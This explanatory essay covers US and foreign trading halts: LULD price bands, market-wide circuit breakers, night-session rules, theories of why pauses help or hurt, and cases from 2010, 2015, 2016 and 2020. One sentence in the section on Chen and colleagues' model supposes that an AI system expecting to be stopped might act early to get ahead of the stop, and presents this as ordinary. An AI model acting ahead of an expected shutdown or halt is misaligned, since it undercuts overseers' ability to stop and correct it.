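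The pause ends only when the listing exchange reports a reopening price, so it has no fixed maximum length. Previously, other venues could restart on their own if the listing exchange had reported no price within ten minutes, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2016). The exchanges removed that option in November 2017, after the disorderly trading of 24 August 2015.

The listing exchange normally restarts a paused share, which creates a single point of failure, so the plan includes a backup. If a technical fault prevents that exchange from reopening the share, other venues can resume trading once the processors publish new price bands, but no sooner than ten minutes after the pause began. Those bands are three times as wide as usual for the first 30 seconds. If a share is still paused in the last ten minutes of the trading day, the listing exchange skips the reopening and goes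 straight to the closing auction.

### When the limit state clears

In the same example with a different buyer, the share reaches $95 at 11:00:20 and the limit state begins, with 40,000 shares on offer. Four seconds later, market makers' programs have bought all of them in ten trades. The limit state ends without a pause, and most investors would never know it had happened. The processors immediately reset the reference price to the five-minute average, including the trades during the limit state, even though the average has moved by less than 1 per cent. The new reference price is about $99.28, which shifts the band to roughly $94.30 at the bottom and $104.25 at the top.

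Most limit states end without a pause. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 limit states in 2025 and 10,763 pauses, or about one pause for every nine limit states. That is about 43 pauses on an average trading day, most of them in smaller companies. The thousand or so large companies in Tier 1 had fewer than one a day combined. Studies from the trial period, cited by the SEC, found that over 90 per cent of limit states ended within five seconds, so quickly that software must have ended nearly all of them.

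A share can also get stuck without entering a limit state. Suppose the band is $95 to $105, the best offer to buy is $94.50 and the best offer to sell is $97. Nobody can sell to the buyer, because the price is outside the band, and nobody is offering shares at $95, the edge of the band. The plan calls this a straddle state, and the 15-second rule doesn't apply. The listing exchange can choose to declare a pause if trading looks abnormal. There were more than a million straddle states in 2025, and some securities spent much of the day in one. They mostly affect thinly traded securities, in which a wide gap between buyers' and sellers' prices is normal, so an automatic pause would probably halt trading in many of them for no good reason.

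### Stopping the whole market

The market-wide rule is simpler because its thresholds don't move during the day. If the S&P 500 closes at 6,000, the next day's thresholds are 5,580 (7 per cent down), 5,220 (13 per cent) and 4,800 (20 per cent).

Suppose the index touches 5,580 at 10:15 a.m. All share trading stops until 10:30. Trading in S&P 500 futures stops too, but resumes five minutes before the halt ends, which should give people a live price to use when they enter orders for shares. Then each listing exchange holds its reopening auctions. If the index later falls to 5,220, trading stops for another 15 minutes. If it falls to 4,800, trading ends for the day.

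The rules change at 3:25 p.m. If the index reaches 5,580 at 3:24, the market closes until 3:39 and has 21 minutes left to trade. From 3:25, trading continues even if the index falls below 5,580 and 5,220, and stops only if it reaches 4,800. The market could therefore fall by almost 20 per cent in its last 35 minutes with no protection except LULD, whose bands are twice as wide for large companies from 3:35.

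The current thresholds first halted trading in March 2020, when the market reached the 7 per cent level on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. The mechanics mostly worked. According to the SEC, more than 9,000 securities stopped trading on time. About 5,000 options trades went through after the halts had begun, and the options exchanges cancelled them. The 15-minute halt is a minimum, since the rule doesn't say when each share has to reopen. All S&P 500 shares were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt, but some other securities took up to 30.

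### Cancelling trades afterwards

Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) price bands don't prevent every absurd trade. Exchanges can still cancel a trade as "clearly erroneous" if its price was so far from the market that it must have been a mistake. The rules for canceling trades are in each exchange's own rulebook and work separately from LULD.

For years the two systems overlapped. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a trade group, complained to the SEC in 2019 that exchanges sometimes cancelled trades inside the LULD band because the cancellation rules used narrower percentages. In the example, the purchase at $96 was inside the band, but an exchange whose test was 3 per cent from $100 could still have cancelled it. Market makers often sell something else at once to offset what they have just bought, so a cancellation can leave them with only the offsetting sale. Firms that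 fear this have a reason to avoid trading in a falling market, when other traders need them most. The group asked for every trade inside the band to stand.

The two rules worked more closely together in January 2023, when some shares on the New York Stock Exchange began the day without an opening auction and started trading before the first bands had arrived. The exchange later applied the LULD percentages to those early trades. Markets Media reports that it decided to cancel about 4,341 trades in 251 securities because they were further from the reference price than a band would have allowed. Most of the cancellations went through on 24 January and the rest were due the next day, so some traders waited overnight to learn what they owned, even though the exchange had a clear numerical test.

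### What people still decide

People set the percentages and time limits for LULD and the market-wide halts in advance and continue to revise them. A committee with one member from each exchange and one from FINRA runs LULD and reports on it every year. For 2025, it saw no need to change the daytime bands.

The limit state leaves almost no time for human judgement, since fifteen seconds is enough for little more than a trader already watching the share to buy or to withdraw an order. The five-minute pause is the first chance to find out why the price moved. The listing exchange can replace the pause with a regulatory halt, which has no preset length. The UTP Plan, which governs the price data for Nasdaq-listed shares, allows these halts when a company has important news to release or when an exchange thinks one is necessary for a fair and orderly market.

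Restarting a halted share involves people less than one might expect. Designated market makers run the auctions on the New York Stock Exchange, including those that follow a halt, and SEC filings from 2020 show that they ran the vast majority electronically. While the trading floor was closed in the pandemic, a temporary rule barred them from running an opening or post-halt auction electronically if the price would be more than 10 per cent away from the last sale.

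On each of the four days in March 2020 when trading halted across the market, staff from the exchanges, clearing houses and regulators joined a conference call before the index had fallen 7 per cent and stayed on it until every share had reopened. They used the call to check that the halt had worked everywhere and to deal with anything that had gone wrong, not to decide whether to halt trading.

### Trading at night

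LULD was written for regular hours, 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m., but exchanges are moving beyond them. Nasdaq, NYSE Arca and others have scheduled their first overnight sessions for 6 December 2026, running from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., Sunday to Thursday nights. Five exchanges have conditional approval to run these sessions (Walia, 2026, *Why 23-Hour Trading Won't Upend Securities Event Studies*). Night trading already takes place on private venues. It made up only 0.9 per cent of US share volume in August 2026, though it had more than quadrupled in a year, according to a Euronews report relayed by UA.News (*US exchanges launch 23-hour stock trading from December 6*).

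The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), issued on 5 August, sets temporary rules for these hours. The band is 20 per cent for most shares and stays fixed overnight. It is based on two prices, the official close and the last ordinary-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m., because companies often publish news after the close. If a share closes at $100 and falls to $90 by 7:45 after poor results, the lower band is $72, 20 per cent below $90, and the upper band is $120, 20 per cent above $100. Cheap shares get proportionally more room, since the band must extend at least $3 each way for any share that closed at $1 or more, so a $5 share can trade between $2 and $8.

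At night there is no 15-second limit state and no automatic pause. Exchanges reject orders outside the band and continue trading within it. They said they left out the pause because they expected too few orders at night for an efficient reopening auction and had no other tested way to restart a share. If serious news has clearly made a share worth far less than its lower limit, a person at the listing exchange can decide to halt it, whereas software makes that decision during the day. The share then stays shut for the rest of the session and reopens when the market is busier.

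As a safeguard of their own, Nasdaq and NYSE Arca will generally accept only limit orders at night, according to the National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026). A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept. The restriction rules out market orders like those that sold Accenture shares for a cent in 2010.

The new bands don't cover 4:00 to 9:30 a.m., between the night session and the regular day, so prices can move freely then. The exchanges left this gap on purpose because many companies publish results in those hours, and the exchanges wanted prices to reflect the news without a limit based on the day before.

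Nobody knows yet how often the night bands will affect trading. The exchanges used trades on Blue Ocean, a private night venue, to estimate that the bands would affect about one security a day and less than 0.1 per cent of volume. But Blue Ocean already rejects orders 20 per cent away from the last price, so the data left out the orders most relevant to the estimate, and the exchanges counted trades beyond 18 per cent instead. They plan to collect better data during 2027 and then propose bands that move with the market, perhaps narrower ones, in time for the last quarter of that year.

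## Why a pause can help a market recover

A reopening auction is only useful if enough traders send orders to it, which is why the night rules have no automatic pause. A pause can't raise a price by itself. It only gives buyers time to return, so the case for pausing depends on a handful of premises:

1. The price fell because buyers were missing, and the company is worth about what it was before.
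2. Buyers exist, but they need time to arrive.
3. They can judge what the share is worth without relying on the runaway price.
4. Nothing important gets worse while everyone waits for them.
5. An auction gathers their orders better than continuous trading does.

If all of these hold, the share should reopen close to the price buyers and sellers would have agreed on in a calm market. If the company really has lost value, the pause only means that the price takes longer to reflect the bad news.

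### Buyers who arrive late

A seller who wants to trade now can't trade directly with a buyer who will arrive in twenty minutes. *Liquidity and Market Structure* (Grossman and Miller, 1988) describes a service called immediacy, in which market makers buy from the seller and hold the shares until the buyer appears. When market makers withdraw, as many did in May 2010, a seller who still insists on trading at once has to accept almost any price, even though the slower buyer's opinion of the company hasn't changed. A pause can help the market recover by making the seller wait for that buyer.

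Kyle and Obizhaeva found some evidence that the speed of selling matters. They used a model of trading to predict how far prices should have fallen in several past crashes. In two flash crashes, in 1987 and 2010, prices fell somewhat further than predicted, and Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest this was because people sold too fast. In 1929 prices fell somewhat less than predicted, perhaps because the selling was slower. These are only a few crashes, and markets in 1929 differed from modern ones in many other ways.

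Some of the delay is practical. *Critical Market Crashes* notes that when brokers call their clients, they may also need to collect more margin, the money traders deposit to cover possible losses.

A pause might also help if the selling would soon stop anyway. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) describes a simulated market in which mistaken orders and stop-loss orders arrive only for a limited period. That period keeps running during a halt, so fewer of these orders reach the market and the price falls less. This assumption is plausible for a faulty program that somebody is about to switch off. It doesn't fit a program with a fixed number of shares to sell, because the program will sell the rest after the pause, as the fund manager's program did in 2010.

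### Not knowing the price

Investors who think a share is cheap may still stay away, even when they are already at their screens. The best-known explanation is in Greenwald and Stein (1991), *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*. Both economists had been on the staff of the presidential task force that investigated the October 1987 crash. Transactional risk is the uncertainty about the price at which an order will fill. It is tiny in a quiet market. When a huge wave of selling arrives, the price on the screen may be out of date by the time an order reaches the exchange, and the risk becomes large enough to keep buyers out.

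A simplified example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 50 funds each think a share is worth $100, give or take $4, and that somebody wants to sell 40,000 shares. Each fund buys more when it expects a larger profit and less when the profit is more uncertain. A standard formula for this is:

shares bought = expected profit per share ÷ (*a* × variance of the profit)

Here *a* measures how much the fund dislikes risk, and it is 0.0005 in this example. Variance is the square of the typical error, so a typical error of $4 gives a variance of 16.

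In a calm market, a fund knows it will pay the current price of $92. It expects a profit of $8 and is uncertain only about the company's value, so it buys 8 ÷ (0.0005 × 16) = 1,000 shares. In a fast market, its order is equally likely to fill at $84 or $100. The average price is still $92, so the expected profit is still $8, but the uncertain fill price adds 8² = 64 to the variance. The fund therefore buys only 8 ÷ (0.0005 × 80) = 200 shares. Together, the 50 funds want 10,000 shares instead of 50,000, even though their estimates of the company's value are the same.

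| | Total demand at $92 | Price at which the funds buy all 40,000 shares |
|---|---|---|
| Each fund knows its fill price | 50,000 shares | $93.60 |
| Fill price uncertain by $8 either way | 10,000 shares | $68.00, on average |

The whole difference of $25.60 comes from uncertainty about the fill price.

A fund could protect itself with a limit order, but a limit order to buy tends to fill when the price is about to fall further, possibly because other traders have heard bad news. The fund might be willing to pay $92 if the other funds were buying too, but it can't write that condition into an order. Greenwald and Stein conclude that neither market orders nor limit orders let traders act on all the information they would need to reach an efficient price.

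A reopening auction removes much of this problem. A fund can send in a ladder of orders, say 800 shares at $93.60 and more at each lower price, and everyone who trades gets the same price. In continuous trading, the same ladder would fill from the top as the price dropped, so the fund would pay $93, $92 and $91 before it knew where the fall would stop. Traders can also watch orders build up during a pause and learn something about what others think.

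Greenwald and Stein claim only that a well-designed circuit breaker may help. Lucy Ackert, who reviewed the research in the Government Office for Science's *The impact of circuit breakers on market outcomes*, notes that their model covers a single stock, so applying it to a market-wide halt requires a further inference. She also quotes their view that a circuit breaker's purpose is "to stimulate value-buyer responsiveness". Value buyers are investors who buy when a share's price is below their own estimate of its worth.

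The funds in the example have such an estimate and stick to it. If they based their estimate on the market price, a fall to $92 would convince them that the share was worth $92, and they would buy nothing with or without a pause. Funds are less likely to rely on the market price for a large company, which many analysts follow, than for a small one that few have studied. An ETF should be easy to value from the prices of the shares it holds, but in May 2010 traders had stopped trusting those share prices too.

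Other measures might also address this kind of uncertainty without stopping trading. Cespa and Vives (2023) model a market in which traders demand more liquidity just as it becomes scarce, so that a small shortage can turn into a rout. This is more likely when the people who could supply liquidity can't see what orders are coming in. In their model, traders are better off overall when everyone can see more of the order flow, and also when more dealers are always in the market. But dealers need a reason to stay through a crash, and in 2010 many had an incentive to leave.

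### When the fall reflects real news

Suppose instead that the company has just lost a lawsuit and its shares are now worth $80. LULD pauses trading as the price falls past $95, but the pause brings in no informed buyers at that price. The sellers wait five minutes and then get $80. Anyone who needs cash during the pause can't raise it by selling these shares.

The economist Eugene Fama made this objection after the 1987 crash, arguing that a halt only postpones volatility until trading resumes. Halting futures trading has another drawback. Moser (1990), writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, pointed out that institutions use share-index futures to manage their risk and that one futures quote gives a price for the whole basket of shares. A halt takes away both services, probably when people most want them.

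A trigger that measures only the price can't distinguish between these cases. *Circuit breakers and market runs*, by Sarah Draus and Mark Van Achter, argues that such a trigger may therefore block people who have good reasons to sell. When exchange staff called halts themselves, they at least knew the reason. Utpal Bhattacharya and Matthew Spiegel studied New York Stock Exchange halts between 1974 and 1988 and found that prices usually kept moving in the same direction after a halt for news and reversed after a halt for an imbalance of orders. This matches the theory's prediction and suggests that the two kinds of price move are different.

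The usual reply is that LULD pauses are short, so most investors lose only five minutes if a pause was a mistake. Many of the studies that found problems with price limits looked at stricter rules. *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017), a paper by two members of the SEC's economics staff, reviews this research. On the Tokyo exchange, daily limits didn't reduce volatility and pushed trading into the following day. In Kuala Lumpur, limits imposed serious costs even when they allowed prices to move by 30 per cent. Both rules could keep a share from reaching its proper price until the next day, whereas LULD lets an auction set the price.

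A short pause leaves traders less time to absorb news. William Christie and two colleagues compared Nasdaq halts in 1997 and 1998 that ended after five minutes with halts that lasted until the next morning. Trading was more volatile and more expensive after the five-minute halts. Overnight halts differ from five-minute ones in more than length, but the comparison suggests that five minutes is a compromise. Regulators chose a pause short enough to do little damage when the news is real, but it may sometimes be too short to help when buyers are missing.

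### What happened after LULD pauses

Moise and Flaherty compared three periods: one when the 2010 rule for single shares was still in force, one when LULD had replaced it only for the larger companies and big funds in Tier 1, and one when LULD covered everything.

| Average per day | 2010 rule (Dec 2012 to Apr 2013) | LULD in Tier 1 only (Jun to Aug 2013) | LULD in both tiers (May to Aug 2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
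| Pauses, Tier 1 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Pauses, Tier 2 | 0.49 | not reported | 29.19 |
| Cancelled trades, Tier 1 | 152 | 114 | 160 |
| Cancelled trades, Tier 2 | 110 | 67 | 120 |

Pauses fell by about half in Tier 1, as the SEC had hoped when it approved the limit state, but rose sixtyfold in Tier 2. The staff suggest that this rise occurred because LULD's bands were tighter than the old rule for Tier 2 shares and because some thinly traded shares started the day with a bad reference price. The first 20 minutes of trading accounted for 61 per cent of Tier 2 pauses, but even excluding those minutes there were about 11 a day, more than twenty times the old figure. The exchanges have since changed both of the opening rules involved, but pauses were even more frequent in 2025.

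The cancelled trades are a rough guide to how often shares traded at absurd prices. They fell in both tiers in the summer of 2013, when LULD covered only one tier, so LULD probably wasn't the cause. A year later they were slightly above their level under the old rule. The data don't include the reason for each cancellation, so there may have been some improvement, but the data show no sign of it.

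Price movements after a pause are better evidence of whether buyers had been missing. In 2014, the price reversed within a minute of the restart after 87 per cent of Tier 1 pauses, and it kept moving in the same direction after none. The remaining 13 per cent were in shares that had barely traded in the minute before the pause. In Tier 2, the price reversed after 46 per cent of pauses and kept moving in the same direction after 1 per cent, while the other 53 per cent were in shares that had barely traded. Prices therefore nearly always reversed where there was enough trading to judge. All these shares had failed to recover in the 15 seconds before the pause, so the pattern is consistent with buyers existing but needing more than 15 seconds to act.

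That evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. Tier 1 had only 16 pauses in those months, and the paper describes its test in two different ways. In one, a Tier 1 share has reversed if it trades within 5 per cent of its last price before the pause. A share that fell from $100 to $95 and reopened at $93 would pass this test, even though it never recovered. In the other, the staff measure from the reference price of $100, and the same share would count as having kept falling. Without a comparison group of similar shares that weren't paused, nobody can know how many prices would have recovered anyway.

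### Comparing pauses with similar price moves

Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, tried to supply the missing comparison between pauses and similar price moves without a pause. Of the 1,513 pauses on Nasdaq between June 2010 and June 2014, they kept 195, in shares that traded often enough to measure. They matched these with 1,755 moves of more than 5 per cent within five minutes in the same shares between January 2009 and May 2010, before the pause rules existed. They then compared trading in the hour before and the hour after each pause or price move.

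The pauses seemed to attract buyers when prices were falling and sellers when prices were rising. These traders began to appear before the pause, and more came during it. Orders sent during a pause stayed in the book longer than usual. The prices they implied settled quickly and helped predict where the share would trade afterwards. Hautsch and Horvath therefore think having a rule matters more than the length of the pause. This fits Greenwald and Stein's theory fairly well, since buyers who know a pause will interrupt a runaway price take less risk by stepping in early.

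For about half an hour after a pause, though, volatility was roughly twice as high as after the comparison moves, and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. Volatility was also higher in the half hour before the pause, which may reflect the magnet effect, where prices move faster towards a halt threshold because traders expect the halt.

Part of the difference may come from how the comparison cases were chosen. The 2010 rule required a move of 10 per cent to trigger a pause, as LULD does for most smaller companies, but a comparison case needed a move of only 5 per cent. Some of the paused shares had probably suffered bigger shocks, which would leave them more volatile even without a pause.

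Results from other studies are mixed. Jonathan Brogaard and Kevin Roshak found that the US pauses made extreme price moves smaller, but that prices then reacted too little to news. Hautsch and Horvath also cite research on similar automatic interruptions in Europe. On Germany's Xetra system, uncertainty about prices fell after an interruption. In Spain, trading volume and price swings rose sharply around an interruption and took about two hours to return to normal.

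Laboratory markets allow a cleaner test, because researchers can run the same market with and without a halt. Ackert and two colleagues compared three sets of rules: no interruption, a temporary halt, and closure for the rest of the session. She reports in her Government Office for Science review that the rules made no difference to how far prices strayed from their expected level. People traded faster when a halt was close, but the halt had no obvious harm or benefit. However, the few people in a laboratory market can all watch it at once, so the experiment may leave out the main benefit of a real pause, which is giving absent buyers time to arrive.

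### The halts of March 2020

The four market-wide halts of March 2020 stopped trading as designed, but it is much harder to say whether they helped. The S&P 500 closed down 7.6 per cent on 9 March, 9.5 per cent on the 12th and 12 per cent on the 16th, each time below the level that had triggered the halt. It closed above that level only on the 18th, when it lost 5.2 per cent.

This doesn't show that the halts failed. The pandemic was real news and getting worse by the day, so there was no reason to expect prices to bounce back as they did in 2010. The halts might still have helped by letting people sell in an orderly way, but trading in every US share stopped at the same moment, so there was no similar share still trading to compare with. Foreign markets had different hours and news. A day on which the index fell only 6 per cent isn't a fair comparison either, because the news that day was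 presumably less bad. The four halts also came within ten days, in the same crisis, so they are closer to one case than four.

Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, studied trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 with three colleagues. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports his view that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" in March 2020 as the index approached the threshold for a halt. Chen thinks the market was working properly and would probably have been fine without the halts. His data undermine the claim that buyers had disappeared before the halts, but they can't show what would have happened in the next 15 minutes if trading had continued.

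Evidence from the 1987 crash is mixed. *Stock Market Crashes and the Performance of Circuit Breakers* (1993) examines the Tel Aviv exchange that October, when trading stopped in some shares but not others. Halts reduced the imbalance of orders at the next day's opening and the initial fall in price, but made no difference in the long run. This would make sense if a halt can bring in buyers but can't change what companies are worth. *Critical Market Crashes* reports that Israel, France and Switzerland, which all had strict circuit breakers in 1987, had some of the largest total losses.

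### A market without a common halt

Cryptocurrencies trade around the clock on many separate venues, and no rule halts trading on all of them. On Friday 10 October 2025, after US share trading had closed for the weekend, President Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin lost more than a tenth of its value within hours, and some smaller tokens briefly lost more than half. Many traders had borrowed to make larger bets, and trading platforms automatically closed their positions when losses used up their deposits. The data firm CoinGlass estimated these forced closures at more than $19 billion within a day. Each forced sale could trigger others, as stop-loss orders do.

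US share trading happened to stop for the weekend, and prices rose on Monday. But Trump had softened his tone on Sunday, which could explain the rise. The tariff threat was also real news, so cryptocurrencies would have fallen somewhat under any rule. A pause might have reduced the part of the fall caused by forced selling, by giving traders time to add money and buyers time to arrive.

A common halt would be hard to arrange, as Preston Vander Vos of the cryptocurrency company Circle explains in a talk summarised as *Mitigating Flash Crashes in DeFi*. DeFi, or decentralised finance, consists largely of programs that run on a blockchain and carry out trades without an operator. Most of their developers designed them so that nobody could change them later. The programs' users are hard to identify, so a regulator would struggle to punish anyone who ignored a halt. Ordinary cryptocurrency exchanges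 could stop trading on their own platforms, but no common rule requires them to stop at the same time.

Vander Vos proposes to build the pause into the token itself. If a price feed showed a steep enough fall, the token's program would refuse all transfers for five minutes, and a message would stop transfers on other blockchains too. His claim that nobody could bypass this seems too strong, because large exchanges record most trades in their own accounts without moving tokens, and much of the forced selling in October 2025 was in futures-like contracts that don't require the token to move either.

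Blocking every transfer would also stop borrowers from sending tokens as extra security for their loans, so some could lose their positions because of the pause. The basic design has no reopening auction, so when transfers restart after five minutes, buyers return to the same fast market with the same doubt about what price they will get.

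## When a halt makes matters worse

If a token's program froze all transfers after a steep fall, as Vander Vos proposes, a borrower who saw the freeze coming would have good reason to move tokens beforehand. Shareholders have a similar reason to sell before a trading halt, and their selling can push the price to the threshold sooner than the news alone would, which is called the magnet effect. Halts have also done harm by stopping some trading while closely related trading continued, and by ending too early, so that the same share paused repeatedly.

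### Selling early to avoid the halt

Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, argued that the prospect of a halt can change what traders do beforehand. A fund that has to sell 30,000 shares today might prefer to spread the sales over three hours, so that buyers have time to absorb them. If a halt looks likely within the hour, the fund may be unable to trade in the other two, so it sells more now, at a worse price. Other funds in the same position do the same, which pushes the price down further and makes the halt more likely. In Subrahmanyam's model, a rule meant to steady prices can therefore make them swing more.

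Traders can also move to another market. Subrahmanyam considers a halt that stops both a main market and a smaller "satellite" market, and finds that traders shift towards the satellite. Prices then move less in the main market and more in the satellite, and it becomes harder to trade in the main market. A regulator who watched only the main market might wrongly conclude that the rule had calmed trading.

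*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) explains why investors would sell early even if nothing forced them to sell that day. Its model has two groups of investors who see the same news but disagree about how fast the whole market's dividend will grow. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares.

Borrowing is fairly safe while the market is open. If the price falls, the optimists sell a few shares at a time and repay part of the debt, so they never owe more than their shares are worth. But in the model a halt lasts until the end of the day, and an optimist who still owed money when trading stopped could lose everything without a chance to sell. The model's investors will not accept any risk of total ruin, so the optimists have to repay all their debt by the time the halt begins. They do this by selling shares to the pessimists, who will buy only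 at a price they consider fair.

Suppose an index fund closed yesterday at $100, and a halt rule stops trading if the price falls to $93. After some bad news, optimists think the fund is worth $98 and pessimists think $93. The optimists own four-fifths of the wealth. Without the rule, the price would be close to the wealth-weighted average of the two opinions, about $97. With the rule, the optimists have to sell the shares they bought with borrowed money, and the pessimists set the price. The fund then falls 7 per cent instead of about 3 per cent, and trading stops.

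If the pessimists owned only a twentieth of the wealth, the price would be $97.75 without the rule but still $93 with it. This is why Chen and colleagues find, to their surprise, that the rule adds more volatility when the pessimists own less of the wealth.

A circuit breaker affects prices well before the market reaches the threshold. Bad news lowers investors' estimates of what the market is worth and also makes a halt more likely, so prices react more strongly as the threshold gets closer. Prices are also somewhat lower all day, even if no halt comes, because buyers allow for the possibility. The rule makes very large daily price swings rarer, but it makes medium-sized swings and high volatility within the day more common.

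The investors in this model act early only to protect themselves against being stuck, not because they panic or want to defeat the rule. An AI system that anticipated being stopped might act early for equally ordinary reasons. The model also implies that regulators can't safely base a threshold on how often the market fell that far before the rule existed, because the rule makes such falls more frequent.

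However, Chen and colleagues assume a market that works perfectly. It has no shortage of buyers like the one Greenwald and Stein describe, so a halt has no problem to solve and the model can mainly show the harm it does. In the 2017 draft, the halt leaves investors worse off. According to a later abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are "circuit breakers" overrated?* (2023), a halt can help or harm investors overall, depending on whether they trade mainly to share risk or to speculate irrationally. The model's halt is also much harsher than the first two US levels, which stop trading for only 15 minutes. An investor with a loan to repay has far less to fear from a 15-minute halt than from one that lasts a whole day.

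### Evidence from real markets

The published version of the paper, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), reports that trading data support the model. According to Vereckey, the researchers used E-Mini futures trades from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest halt threshold at each moment. As the market neared the threshold, volatility rose at an increasing rate, sharp price falls became more likely and trading increased.

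This is what the magnet effect would look like, but a frightened market would look roughly the same without any halt rule. A market close to the threshold has already fallen a long way that day, and prices usually move more after a big fall. The US market also rarely gets close to a 7 per cent loss, so the most relevant data presumably come from a handful of days.

Some researchers have looked for the effect and not found it. Marcelle Arak and Richard Cook studied US Treasury bond futures, and Henk Berkman and Onno Steenbeek studied futures on Japanese shares. Both studies found that prices did not speed up towards the daily limit. Those limits fix the worst price at which people can trade but don't stop trading, so a seller may still find a buyer at the limit and has less reason to hurry. Hautsch and Horvath's results for US pauses are mixed, since volatility was higher before a pause but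 buyers had also begun to arrive.

The idea has more support in theory than in the data. A review by the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that models of market behavior near the threshold tend to produce a magnet effect. Antonio Bernardo and Ivo Welch reached a related result in 2004 with a different model, in which investors sell because they fear having to sell later in a worse market, much as depositors rush to withdraw their money before a bank runs out.

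### China's four-day circuit breaker

The China Securities Regulatory Commission responded to violent swings in Chinese share prices in 2015 with a market-wide circuit breaker that took effect in January 2016. It followed the CSI 300, an index of 300 major companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the index fell 5 per cent from the previous close, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7 per cent.

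The index hit both thresholds on Monday 4 January, the first trading day under the rule. After the 15-minute halt, it fell from the first threshold to the second in only seven minutes. On Thursday 7 January it hit both again, and the session lasted half an hour, including the 15-minute halt. The commission suspended the rule the same day.

China's rule was closer to the one in Chen and colleagues' model than the US rule is, because its second threshold locked investors in until the next day. That threshold was only two percentage points below the first, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the halt on 4 January could see that they might have only a few minutes left. In the United States, the index has to fall another six percentage points after the first halt to trigger the second, which also lasts only 15 minutes.

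But there was also bad news that week. A survey published on Monday indicated that Chinese factories were still cutting output, and on Thursday the central bank set a weaker exchange rate for the yuan. Investors also knew that a temporary ban on sales by large shareholders was due to expire on Friday. Share prices kept falling after the commission suspended the rule, and by the end of January the CSI 300 was about a fifth below where it began the year. Much of the fall would probably have happened without the rule, though perhaps more slowly.

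The seven minutes are harder to explain by news, since nothing suggests that investors learned anything so important that quickly. Fear of the second threshold is a natural explanation. Another is that many people decided during the halt to sell and all sent their orders when it ended, which would have pushed the price down even if the next threshold had been far away.

The 5 per cent threshold may also have been too tight for such a volatile market. A 5 per cent fall is rare in an index that typically moves 1 per cent a day, but it is only twice the usual move in one that typically moves 2.5 per cent, so the halt will often interrupt people who are trading for sensible reasons. Hui Chen told Vereckey that China should have set a wider band than a mature market like the United States.

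In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues studied both days and judged that the circuit breakers had failed, which is hard to dispute. The magnet effect probably contributed, but two days in the same week are too little evidence to separate its effect from those of bad news and a badly chosen threshold.

Chen also advises regulators to look for more direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying only on how far the price has fallen. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, which presents another model with a magnet effect, finds that the effect is weaker if high volatility triggers the halt. Traders could presumably learn to anticipate a volatility trigger too, but that would be harder than watching an index approach a published number. Halts would be harder still to anticipate if officials decided when to call them, and officials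 can consider more than the price. The drawback is that officials may hesitate, which preset rules are supposed to prevent.

### The morning of 24 August 2015

Fear of a halt also affected US trading on Monday 24 August 2015, although no market-wide halt occurred. Share prices had fallen heavily in Asia, and the selling spread. The E-Mini reached its 5 per cent limit before the stock market opened and was paused from 9:25 to 9:30 a.m., according to an SEC staff note reproduced in part in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. SPY, the large S&P 500 fund, opened 5.2 per cent below Friday's close and was down 7.8 per cent by 9:35. By 9:40 it had risen back above its opening price.

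LULD paused trading 1,278 times that day, compared with 39 on a typical day. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of these pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly ETFs. The other 220 were mainly in ordinary company shares. Most of the pauses came in the first hour.

The NYSE interviewed market makers about that morning with help from the consultants McKinsey. *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) gives the exchange's account. Many of the firms wanted to buy more but held back, partly because the S&P 500 seemed close to the 7 per cent fall that triggers a market-wide halt, which could have forced them to keep their purchases for longer than planned. This is the lock-in risk from Chen and colleagues' model, except that here it kept buyers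 away instead of making holders sell. Interviews after the event are weak evidence of how much this risk mattered, especially since the firms gave many other reasons for holding back.

### Funds without reliable prices

A market maker in an ETF normally works out the fund's value from the prices of the shares the fund holds. After buying the fund, the market maker sells those shares, or something whose price moves with theirs, to protect itself against a general fall. Both steps depend on being able to trade the shares.

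On 24 August, many of the shares opened late. Nasdaq and NYSE Arca, where most ETFs were listed, opened electronically at 9:30. The NYSE's designated market makers took longer over shares with large imbalances of orders. The exchange had opened only 38 per cent of the S&P 500 companies it listed by 9:35, and 86 per cent by 9:45. On an average day that year, 98 per cent of all NYSE securities had opened by 9:35. The unopened shares still traded on other exchanges, but at less reliable prices. LULD pauses then interrupted trading in some of the shares that had opened.

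Suppose a fifth of a fund's value is in shares that have no reliable price and could be worth 10 per cent more or less than their last price. The value of the whole fund is then uncertain by 2 per cent either way. Market makers usually earn a few hundredths of a per cent from gaps between a fund's price and the value of the shares it holds, so many would stop trading or demand a much bigger gap. Wilson and colleagues add that some firms' automatic checks probably treated the extreme prices as faulty data and shut down their trading programs, as in 2010.

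A slow opening or a pause may be good for each share on its own, but it causes harm when people can still sell a fund that holds those shares. The harm can also spread to options. SEC staff found that many options on the most volatile ETFs temporarily had no quotes, which left traders with one less way to protect themselves.

The late openings also distorted the index that triggers the market-wide halt. Trading should stop when the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent. The company that calculates the index generally uses prices from the exchange where each share is listed, so it used Friday's closing price for each NYSE-listed share until the NYSE opened trading in it. The latest trades on all venues implied a fall of 8 per cent, but the published index fell only 5.2 per cent, so the halt was not triggered.

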